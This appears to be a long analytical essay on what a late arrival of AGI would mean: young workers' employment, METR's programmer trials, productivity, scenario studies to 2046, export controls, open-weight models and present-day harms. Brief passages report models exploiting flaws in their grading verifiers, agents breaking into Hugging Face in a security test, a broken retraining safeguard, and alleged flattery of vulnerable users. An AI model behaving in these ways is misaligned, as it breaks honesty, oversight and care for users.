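National averages can hide large effects on small groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used ADP payroll records to compare occupations with different exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap had been 15% a year earlier, and there was no such gap among experienced workers.

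Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people, with little sign that they are dismissing more. Employment has fallen most where people use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. Young people have also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks once they account for education, part of it opened before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys give smaller estimates. Mihov thinks technology companies that blame AI for job cuts are making excuses for overhiring during and after the pandemic. That may be true of some companies, but the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept widening long after interest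 rates peaked. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI has had some effect on people early in their careers. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

If AGI is late, the gap means that employers who stopped hiring juniors would find fewer experienced staff when they needed them in the 2040s. People who were 22 to 25 in 2026 will be 42 to 45 in 2046, the age at which many professionals run teams and train others. If AGI arrived in 2030, those employers might never miss the juniors they didn't hire.

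Developers can influence whether AI replaces workers or assists them. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that too much AI research aims to replace workers and too little aims to make teams of people and AI more capable. They are right that the technology does not determine either outcome, but a firm that can save a salary has a strong reason to prefer automation.

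### METR's trials with programmers

Surveys rely on people to judge how much AI helps them, and METR's 2025 trial showed how wrong those judgements can be. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers had expected it to save them time and afterwards still believed it had. The trial ran from February to June 2025, so it tested models that are now long out of date.

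METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original programmers returned, and this time AI cut their task time by 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

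METR thinks the figures are too low. By then many programmers refused to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who took part did not submit tasks they did not want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If the programmer submits only the seven, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, although the saving across all ten is 27.5%.

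METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part, and it could not accurately time programmers who ran several agents at once. AI had become useful enough to make the experiment unreliable, and METR is now redesigning it.

In METR's May survey (METR, 2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

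Trials in other occupations have often found larger gains. In a writing experiment described by Quality Digest, professionals with access to ChatGPT took about 40% less time and produced better work. But short writing tasks suit a chatbot well, and the writers, unlike METR's programmers, did not have to fit the result into a large project they had maintained for years.

### Why gains on tasks may not add up

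The simplest reason that large time savings on one task become small savings overall is that most jobs contain many tasks. A manager who spends five hours of a 40-hour week writing, and uses AI to do it in 40% less time, saves two hours, or 5% of the week. Across the American workforce, people use AI in 5.3% of their working hours and save time equal to 2.1% of those they work, so they get about as much done in an hour with AI as in 1.4 hours without it.

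Saved time may not become extra output either. Quality Digest reports that when AI was saving 1.6% of work hours in early 2025, researchers estimated that this raised productivity by up to 1.3%. At the same ratio, today's 2.1% saving would raise productivity by up to 1.7%. Yet Furman thinks AI has added only about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Part of the difference may be that employees keep some of the saved time for themselves. Delays elsewhere may also contribute, since a lawyer who drafts a contract in an hour instead of a day still has to wait two weeks for the other side to reply.

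Firms also use AI to compete for the same customers. If every company writes more persuasive advertisements, each may need them to keep up, but customers still have the same amount of money to spend.

The work that AI cannot do also limits the gains, just as it limits how much faster AI research goes when AI speeds up only the coding. If AI eliminated the cost of tasks that account for 10% of all production costs in the economy, the same spending would buy only about 11% more. To keep raising output for twenty years, AI has to spread to new tasks or help people invent things. Research could be the most important exception to this limit, because a better battery or drug benefits people who have never used AI.

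### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Electricity may be too slow a precedent. In Harvard's tracker, generative AI reached a given level of use at work in a third of the time that personal computers took. AI had a head start because people could use it on computers and phones they already owned, whereas someone had to buy each PC. The comparison also counts anyone who uses AI at all, so it measures how quickly people try AI rather than how quickly they reorganise work around it.

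A stronger objection is that AI could do the reorganising. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects a new system to an old one, document how an office works and train the staff. In the blog post *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that there is no reason to think any task a person can do is beyond AI, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing a job and train AI on the recordings.

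If this is right, AGI will probably arrive early, and how firms adapt to weaker AI will soon stop mattering. In a long-timeline world, managing people through a difficult change may be part of the work that AI still cannot do. Andon Labs' AI café manager was not ready for that work, as it ordered eggs that nobody could cook. But AI could speed up adaptation without managing it. New firms could also organise around AI from the start and take customers from firms that adapt too slowly. Neither would remove limits that come from law or trust, such as a rule that a licensed doctor must sign a prescription.

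### What the 2026 data imply about 2046

Current adoption is very weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Most firms might still be using today's AI lightly whether AGI were four or 30 years away. Similarly, nobody in 1899 could have used electric motors' 5% share to work out how good the motors would become.

Extrapolating the data does not help much, because a single year fits very different growth paths. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share of US work hours that AI saves rose from 1.62% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16% in the first quarter of 2026. If the share keeps rising by 0.54 percentage points a year, it will reach 13% in 2046. If it keeps growing by a third each year, it will pass 50% in 2037. The tracker's figure for August 2026, 2.1%, suggests that growth may have paused.

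The data support a rough range for what AI short of AGI could add. If the 1.4% gain that the executives forecast over three years continued at the same pace for two decades, AI would raise productivity by about 10%. Furman told Yicai that he expects AI to help lift productivity growth from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, which would make output per hour about 22% higher after 20 years than growth of 1.5% would. At the 10% annual growth that some people in Silicon Valley expect, output per hour would rise nearly sevenfold over the same period, but the 2026 figures show no sign of that yet.

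## Scenario studies and conditional forecasts of the years to 2046

To study the next twenty years, researchers ask experts what would happen if AI improved at a given speed, or write scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the future might unfold. Most of this work focuses on the years to 2030, so the rest of the 2030s and the 2040s get much less attention.

### Economic forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress

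*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted finished them. Younger and European economists were more likely to take part, so the researchers gave more weight to answers from older and non-European economists.

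Respondents made forecasts for three scenarios for AI ability in 2030, much like those in LEAP's first wave. In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant that can review scientific literature as well as a capable PhD student. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

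The rapid scenario is close to AGI by 2030, so a world in which AGI comes after 2046 would start from one of the other two scenarios. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for the United States. Growth is the annual average over the five years before each date, and labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Forecast | Recent figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
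|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of national income, 2050 | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI, 2050 | 3.35% | 25% | 45% | 62% |
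| Median household income after inflation, 2050 | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |

Growth of 2.0% a year would make the American economy 64% larger after 25 years. That annual rate is slower than recent growth, even though people would use AI in a quarter of their working hours. In their written answers, economists said an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars could cancel out gains from AI. The income of middle-income households would rise by only 14% between 2023 and 2050.

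Ageing also explains much of the fall in participation. Karger and colleagues use the slow scenario as a rough baseline with little job loss from AI. By 2050, participation is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. With about 270 million American adults, that is 11 million fewer people in the labour force, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. They warn that worlds with fast and slow AI progress would differ in other ways too.

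These forecasts don't quite describe a long wait for AGI, because the conditions apply only to 2030. Someone who imagined slow progress until then could still expect AGI in 2040 and include its effects in a forecast for 2050. A forecast conditional on AGI not arriving by 2046 might be lower, but Karger and colleagues did not ask for one.

The economists disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become. Their median forecasts imply that the economy of 2050 would be about 40% larger after rapid progress than after slow progress. A growth model from RAND gives a much bigger difference. By 2045, an economy with autonomous agents is nearly four times larger than one that uses AI only as a tool. Growth in the two economies differs by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. A steady gap of that size would make one economy only about twice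 as large as the other after 20 years, so a few simulations with extremely fast growth may account for much of the result. The model also assumes that developers make the agents safe. The income a country would forgo if AGI came late is therefore very uncertain, even for people who agree about the technology.

### The Plateau and its two endings

The most detailed scenario of a stall in AI progress is "The Plateau", one of five that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations. It starts by assuming that developers run out of good training data, so bigger models bring little improvement. It also assumes that agents stay unreliable on long tasks, that firms take years to fit AI into their work, and that investors, worried by a trade war and disappointed by the results, stop paying for huge training runs.

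In the story, developers spend 2026 training models by trial and error, with software "verifiers" to grade each attempt. This works well for narrow tasks, but every field needs its own verifier, and the models often learn to exploit its flaws. By the end of the year progress has levelled off. Developers turn to smaller models that run on phones and laptops, and volunteers adapt them to local languages and communities. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt at a breakthrough by training a model with five times the compute of any earlier public model.

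In the first ending, "A Bright Winter", FrontierAI's new agent is only a little more reliable than the old one, shares in AI companies crash, and many start-ups close. People keep using existing AI tools, though. Doctors learn to check an AI's diagnosis against their own, competition from free models keeps prices low, and slower change gives everyone time to adapt. Cybercrime rises, but large organisations have good defences. Investors cautiously return during 2028, and by 2029 most people see AI as an ordinary tool.

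In "Decentralised Mayhem", the gamble works. A rival, OmniAI, soon matches the new agent and releases an open-weight version, which anyone can download and run. OmniAI has built in protection against harmful retraining, but a research group breaks it in December 2027. Criminals use the altered model to attack shops, logistics networks and town governments. Nobody can recall the copies, so the United States, the European Union and China ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Small firms end up paying the makers of closed models for protection.

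The disorder in the second ending follows a technical breakthrough, so that ending isn't really about a plateau, and the two endings can't show whether a stall would turn out well or badly. They do show how much depends on who can get hold of a capable model. Closed models can cause trouble too. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

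Most of the story's account of 2026 has turned out to be wrong. AI progress sped up instead of levelling off, and investment kept growing, although OpenAI had trouble raising money. Özcan and colleagues also imagined a European company almost level with the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

Their explanation of why agents disappoint has held up better. AI is still strongest at tasks that software can grade and much weaker at messy office work. If nobody finds a good way to grade management or negotiation, a plateau could still begin around 2030. But the Bright Winter lasts less than two years before investors return. Delaying AGI until 2046 would require a much longer stall, or several.

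### Slow progress in the British and OECD scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, takes account of AI's rapid progress since 2023. In its slowest scenario, "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because of limited compute, poor data for specialised work and weaknesses in the design of current models.

AI in this scenario is still well ahead of today's. By 2030 it writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. It remains poor at open-ended work and does not keep skills it learns on the job, so people still set goals, negotiate and make sensitive decisions. Many office workers manage several agents and check on them from time to time. Job losses are mostly among junior staff, and people who change careers often have to accept much lower pay.

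In one scenario, a fall in AI shares in 2028 makes credit harder to get and slows British growth, but does not cause a recession. Large technology companies survive while many start-ups fail. Populist parties campaign against AI, which discourages hospitals, schools and courts from using it. Developers put more effort into products and factories, which benefits China because it has more energy and manufacturing capacity.

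A second scenario, "Open Frontier", has the same low score for AI's abilities but a very different society. Open-weight models nearly match closed ones, so AI is cheap and more firms use it. Criminals use it too, and defenders struggle to keep up. On the office's five-point scales, adoption is about 3, compared with 1 in Slow Burn, and security is 2, compared with 4. A government that knew AGI would come late would therefore still have much of its planning to do. Neither scenario includes a response by the British government, because officials are meant to use the scenarios to test possible policies.

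The Government Office for Science also looks briefly at 2040. If firms overcome the obstacles to using AI, growth and job losses could both increase. Otherwise, AI's economic effect could resemble that of computers in the 1990s. The office thinks a long slowdown would make it more likely that a sudden breakthrough catches institutions unprepared.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, distinguishes a scenario in which progress stalls from one in which it slows. The difference becomes very large over decades. Suppose that the best models can do 16-hour software tasks in 2030, the same length as in 2026, and that the length of task they can do then doubles only every two years. By 2046 it would still have grown 256-fold, to about 4,000 hours, or two working years. For AGI to arrive in 2046 or later, progress must either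 nearly stop or leave out abilities that software tasks do not measure.

### How the setting changes

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord considers what would change during a longer wait. If transformative AI came in 2028, the US president and most of the leading AI companies would probably be the same as now. There will have been two more presidential elections by 2035 and five by 2046. By 2035 a financial crash may also have ruined today's leading companies, and the technology could be different, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord wrote.

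Ord thinks unemployment could reach double figures by 2035 and make voters demand much stricter rules. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2050 is only 5% after slow progress and 6% after rapid progress, but they give about a 10% chance that it will be near 10% or higher. These figures count only people who are looking for work, so if people give up looking, job losses could appear mainly as lower participation in the labour force.

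Public anger could come before mass unemployment. In Slow Burn, it is strong enough to limit the use of AI when few jobs have been lost. Voters may also want remedies that few experts support. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Ord writes that people who warn about AI catastrophe could lose influence if years go by without one.

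Ord also raises the possibility of a war over Taiwan. A Chinese invasion could cut the West off from its largest source of chips, and in Open Frontier a geopolitical conflict slows AI down by disrupting supplies. Even a small annual risk adds up over decades. If the chance of war were 2% a year, to take an illustrative figure, it would be about 8% over four years but 33% over twenty. The annual risk could rise or fall as governments change or as other countries build chip factories.

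#### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so nobody has seen how such controls work over decades. Ord suspects they will backfire if AGI is late. Chinese firms that cannot buy the best chips have a strong reason to make their own, and by 2035 they will have had 13 years to learn. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the rules, but was thinking about shorter timelines.

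Özcan and colleagues make the opposite assumption in another of their scenarios, "Big AI", in which China cannot fully overcome the restrictions despite heavy investment. That scenario ends in 2029, so both assumptions could be right. Controls might hold China back for the first few years and then become less effective as its own industry matures.

A lag in chips matters more when chips improve faster. At the recent rate of about 49% a year, a country whose chips are five years behind pays 7.3 times as much for the same amount of computing. If its industry narrows the lag to two years, it pays 2.2 times as much. If improvement slows to 20% a year everywhere, a country five years behind pays only 2.5 times as much, which a determined government could afford. Export controls would therefore weaken fastest if China caught up while chips were also improving more slowly.

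The Government Office for Science thinks slow AI progress would make China more likely to overtake the United States. But Daniel Kokotajlo believes Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. If he is right, a stall would let Chinese developers catch up, but they would need their own ideas to get ahead.

#### Open-weight models

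Open-weight models are already close behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The true gap is probably larger, because leading companies have stronger unreleased models.

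A three-month gap matters less when progress is slow. If time horizons double every four months, a model three months behind can handle tasks about 60% as long as those the leading model can handle. If they double once a year, it can handle tasks 84% as long. But the gap could grow if the companies that pay for open models ran short of money or decided to keep their best work secret.

Over twenty years, a lag of a few months or even two years between closed and open models hardly matters. Unless companies or governments stop open releases, almost anything a closed model can do in 2030 will be available to everyone well before 2046. Laws such as the ban in Decentralised Mayhem would be hard to maintain, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations to train today will fall below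 the limit in a little over two years, when it will take fewer than 10²⁶. If efficiency grows by only 50% a year, the same reduction will take just under six years. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered models that universities and small firms train.

#### The supply of researchers

Ageing populations could also slow AI research by leaving fewer people to do it. In the economists' slow scenario, participation in 2050 is about 5% below its 2025 level, a fall of roughly 0.2% a year. This is far smaller than the growth in AI companies' staff, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at 60% a year. No company could keep that up for long, whatever the birth rate, because one with 1,000 researchers now would need 12 million in 20 years.

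The number of human AI researchers must therefore grow much more slowly well before 2046, though ageing is only a minor cause. Companies can still recruit from other fields and countries, and AI can do some of the work. A shortage of researchers would matter most if the ideas still needed for AGI could come only from people. Growth in AI research would then depend on how many talented people chose the field and how long they took to train.

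Ageing may affect AI more through demand. Economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the American labour force in 2025 to 52.5% in 2050. A country that needs so many carers will have fewer people for other work and more reason to automate it. In Decentralised Mayhem, ageing populations and high healthcare costs are among the reasons European governments refuse to restrict open-weight models until it is too late.

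### A delay that governments choose

Technology, money or war holds AI back in all of these worlds. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which instead describes a delay that governments agree on. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to take perhaps a decade over changes that could otherwise happen in a single year.

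Kokotajlo explained the plan in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours. The two governments ban runaway improvement of AI by AI. Developers publish how they train their models, so outsiders can check for dangerous work and hidden loyalties, and other companies and countries catch up. Each government regulates its own companies but lets the other verify what they do. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments can declare and inspect, and Kokotajlo thinks the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

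The agreement also needs a provision for its own collapse. Chips pile up during a pause, so if the deal failed, developers could race ahead with 10 or 100 times as much compute as before. The plan in that case is to destroy the data centres built after the agreement. The danger remains even if spending stops growing, because chips that improve by 49% a year would eventually increase computing power about 54-fold every ten years.

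Life would change quickly under Plan A, even with its limits on AI. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments use tradable limits on compute to keep it from more than doubling each year. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development once AI is better, cheaper and faster than top human experts. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a "citizens' dividend" from the new wealth. World output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, which would take 267 years at the 2% annual rate in the economists' slow scenario.

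The agreement in Plan A therefore postpones superintelligence rather than AGI, since AI that outperforms top experts at lower cost has already passed the AGI threshold. To delay AGI, governments would have to stop AI development much earlier. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed as capable as it is today, its effects over 20 years would be as large as the internet's. That scenario resembles Slow Burn more than Plan A.

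Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's writers see a 5–20% chance that the plan or something like it will happen. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at around 15% even if it does. One commenter on the announcement doubted that the plan was politically realistic, because presidential candidates would first have to accept that superintelligence is near, and a government that believed this might take over the AI companies. The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody learns how to make superintelligence safe, so the pause could last past 2046.

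### Four kinds of delay

A good scenario shows that its events could fit together, but not that they are likely. The Government Office for Science deliberately gives no probabilities. Adding detail can make a scenario more convincing but less probable, because more things have to happen, as with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps. The Plateau, for example, needs all four of its starting assumptions to hold.

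Scenarios are still useful for preparing. Sarma and colleagues compare them to military planning for a war over Taiwan, which officials do without first agreeing on how likely the war is. In such planning, the cause of a delay matters as much as its length. A technical stall could end suddenly, for example, because companies might keep buying chips for their existing products. If spending stayed level from 2030 and a new method arrived in 2046, its inventors could have several hundred times as much computing power as was available when progress stopped. A funding slump would leave fewer chips and probably end more gradually.

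The table compares four pure cases, partly by inference from the studies above. A real delay would probably mix them.

| | Technical stall | Funding slump | Slow diffusion | Treaty like Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the delay | AI lacks an ability or the data to learn it | Investors and lenders hold back | Firms, laws and public distrust slow adoption | Governments limit development |
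| Is AGI itself late? | Yes, until someone finds a new method | Only if the slump is long or AGI was still far off | Not necessarily, but its effects are | No, but superintelligence is |
| What AI can do meanwhile | Excels at code and mathematics, does open-ended work badly | Improves slowly as chips get cheaper | Much more than most firms use it for | Outperforms top experts by the mid-2030s |
| Economic growth | About 2% a year | Lower for a year or two, then about 2% | 2–3% a year, with larger gains later | Up to 100% a year |
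| Jobs | Juniors suffer most | Juniors suffer most, and AI companies cut staff | Work changes gradually | 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 |
| Rivals and open-weight models | Catch up with the leaders | Catch up if their own funding lasts | Stay close behind | Reach the permitted level |
| What ends the delay | A new idea | Better revenue or government money | Reorganised firms and new laws | Proof of safety, or the treaty's collapse |
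| Risk of a sudden jump | High if the idea can use existing chips | Moderate | Low for AI's abilities, higher if firms all adopt at once | High if the treaty collapses |

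## How a long wait changes the stakes of present-day harms

If AGI would end a harm that AI systems already do to people, for example by making a faulty system obsolete, that harm would also last longer if AGI arrives late. It would last five years if AGI comes in 2031 and twenty if it comes in 2046, so preventing it today is worth more if AGI is late.

### How the wait changes total harm

How much more depends on whether the harm is growing. Let h be the harm done each year at today's level, r the net rate at which it grows, and T the number of years until AGI. Wider use of AI raises r, while courts, regulators and developers lower it. Adding up the harm over the whole wait gives:

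total harm = h × (e^(rT) − 1) / r

If r is zero, the total is simply h × T. The table gives totals in years of harm at today's level.

| Net growth of the harm (r) | Total if AGI takes 5 years | Total if AGI takes 20 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30% | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| −10% | 3.9 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 5% | 5.7 | 34.4 | 6 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 268 | 31 |

If a harm grows by 5% a year, a 20-year wait brings about six times as much of it as a five-year wait. If institutions adapt and the harm shrinks by 10% a year, the longer wait brings only 2.2 times as much, because nearly half of the harm happens in the first five years. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that nobody is correcting.

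Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and the later possible dates contribute more to the expected total harm before then. If AGI is equally likely to take five years or twenty, and annual harm grows by 5% a year, the twenty-year case accounts for 86% of that expected total.

A long wait for AGI also adds the most value to remedies that are slow to take effect but last a long time. A law that takes three years to have any effect prevents two years of harm if AGI is five years away and 17 years of harm if it is 20 years away, or 8.5 times as much when r is zero. If instead the harm grows by 5% a year and a safeguard becomes 20% less effective each year as people find ways around it, the amount of harm it prevents falls by 15% a year, and the safeguard is only 1.8 times as valuable with a 20-year wait as with a five-year one.

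The growth of present-day harms also depends on why AGI is delayed. A funding slump would slow the construction of data centres and the growth in pollution from them. A technical stall would give courts and regulators time to catch up with models that had stopped changing. In both cases the wait is long but harms grow more slowly, so extrapolating today's growth rates to 2046 would be a mistake.

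### Whether AGI would end the harm

Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, gives a reason to count only the years before transformative AI: it would probably disrupt any plan meant to produce results later. But it could disrupt a plan to reduce a harm without ending the harm itself. Swindlers could use AGI, just as their victims could. A tax office might keep an old fraud-detection model for years after something better existed. People already harmed might not recover.

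If half of the harm continued after an early AGI, the ratio of total harm with late AGI to total harm with early AGI would fall from six to 1.7. With 5% growth, harm totals 5.7 units in the first five years and would total 28.7 over the next 15 without AGI. Halving that later harm to 14.3 gives a 20-year total of 20 with early AGI, against 34.4 with late AGI. If AGI instead doubled the harm, early arrival would be worse, with a total of 63.

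So the premise has to be checked for each harm separately, along with the growth rate.

### Wrongful decisions by governments

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, one of the best-documented cases, the tax office stopped parents' benefits between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

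In 2013 the office introduced an algorithm that gave each applicant a risk score. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) explains that people without Dutch nationality got higher scores. The system adjusted itself over time with no meaningful human oversight, which reinforced the pattern. A civil servant had to review each case it flagged, but was not told why the score was high.

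The algorithm was only part of the cause. The wrongful demands began nine years before it existed, and people made the rule that a small mistake meant full repayment. A fairer algorithm would have changed who was investigated, but the rule would still have ruined many of them.

Redress for the affair has taken longer than the period in which the algorithm was used. The public learned of the affair in 2018, and the government fell over it in January 2021. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported in October 2026 that the minister in charge hoped to finish by the end of 2027. About 70,000 people had come forward, and the government had recognised 44,000 of them as victims. The budget was approaching €12 billion, more than 4,000 times the €2.75 million fine that the data protection agency gave the tax office in 2021.

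Even the 2027 target is doubtful. The foundation that handles many claims for extra compensation was settling about 300 a month in September and needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Those figures imply a backlog of roughly 10,000 claims, which would take until the summer of 2029 to clear at 300 a month. The state's obligations may also grow. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a ruling published on 25 November in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

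The number of victims is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC. NRC's sources said that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims, and that ministers and senior officials had ignored warnings about this. The ministry did not explicitly deny the claim, but said nobody could know without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, the state paid at least €600 million to the wrong people because it was afraid of treating parents unfairly again.

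This kind of harm may be growing in the Netherlands, where the government is using more systems of this type. In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination described an "explosive growth" in linked government datasets and called for a temporary halt to profiling in fraud and crime enforcement (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). Two professors who study data and AI led the work (University of Amsterdam, *Risk profiling by the government*, 2026). The student grants agency had repeated part of the tax office's mistake, with an algorithm that picked out too many students from areas with many migrants, and the government set aside €61 million to repay them. Yet the government decided to keep a discrimination test for public agencies voluntary, although MPs had asked for it to be compulsory (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

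The Dutch state is therefore compensating past victims while profiling becomes more entrenched. The redress is due to end about 14 years after the algorithm was introduced. If another agency made the same mistake in 2026 and took as long to correct it, it would finish in 2040. Most of that work would come after a great upheaval if AGI arrived in 2031, but an arrival in 2046 would leave time to complete the correction and learn from it.

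AGI might not end wrongful decisions either. It could review every benefits decision cheaply and catch many errors, but only if the government wanted to know about them. In the Dutch affair, officials including Sandra Palmen, now the minister in charge of redress, had warned about the injustice early on.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

The best figures on distressed chatbot users come from OpenAI, which has an interest in the results. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. For every 100 million weekly users, that is 150,000, 70,000 and 150,000 people respectively, with some overlap.

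These are counts of people in distress, most of whom may have been in distress before they opened the app. The counts are also very sensitive to detection errors. Suppose 1,500 in a million users are at risk, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65–80%. On a set of deliberately hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model met the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77%. Whether an answer meets that standard is partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A lower failure rate also does not guarantee less harm, because the number of conversations can grow. A 65% cut leaves 35%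 of the bad answers, so their number would return to its old level if there were about 2.9 times as many such conversations.

Researchers do not yet know how often chatbots cause illness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 relevant articles among 3,137. They show that chatbots often respond inappropriately by clinical standards and that people who use them compulsively tend to have more symptoms. However, people with more symptoms may also turn to chatbots more. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" describes case reports and is not a diagnosis. These reports can suggest how a flattering chatbot might feed a delusion but cannot establish that it did.

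American courts may produce better evidence, although the lawsuits themselves don't prove the allegations. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and private claimants filed five more complaints that week. The states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and flattered users to make them dependent. By 1 December, one group of coordinated cases against the company included 33 lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

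*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by saying its protections for young people lead the industry. In August it had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter limits and parental controls. The states are following a strategy that won $942 million from Meta, so developers have a financial reason to keep improving their protections for young people.

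This seems the easiest of the four harms to correct, because a company can change every conversation at once by changing one model. That is not true of open-weight models that people run on their own computers, or of small companies selling artificial companions, which may earn more from users who cannot stop. If r is negative for the large developers and positive for the rest, the harm could shrink for a few years and then grow again as users move away from the large developers.

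### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

Sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated images or videos that show real people naked or in sexual acts, have grown fastest. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, and that roughly 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

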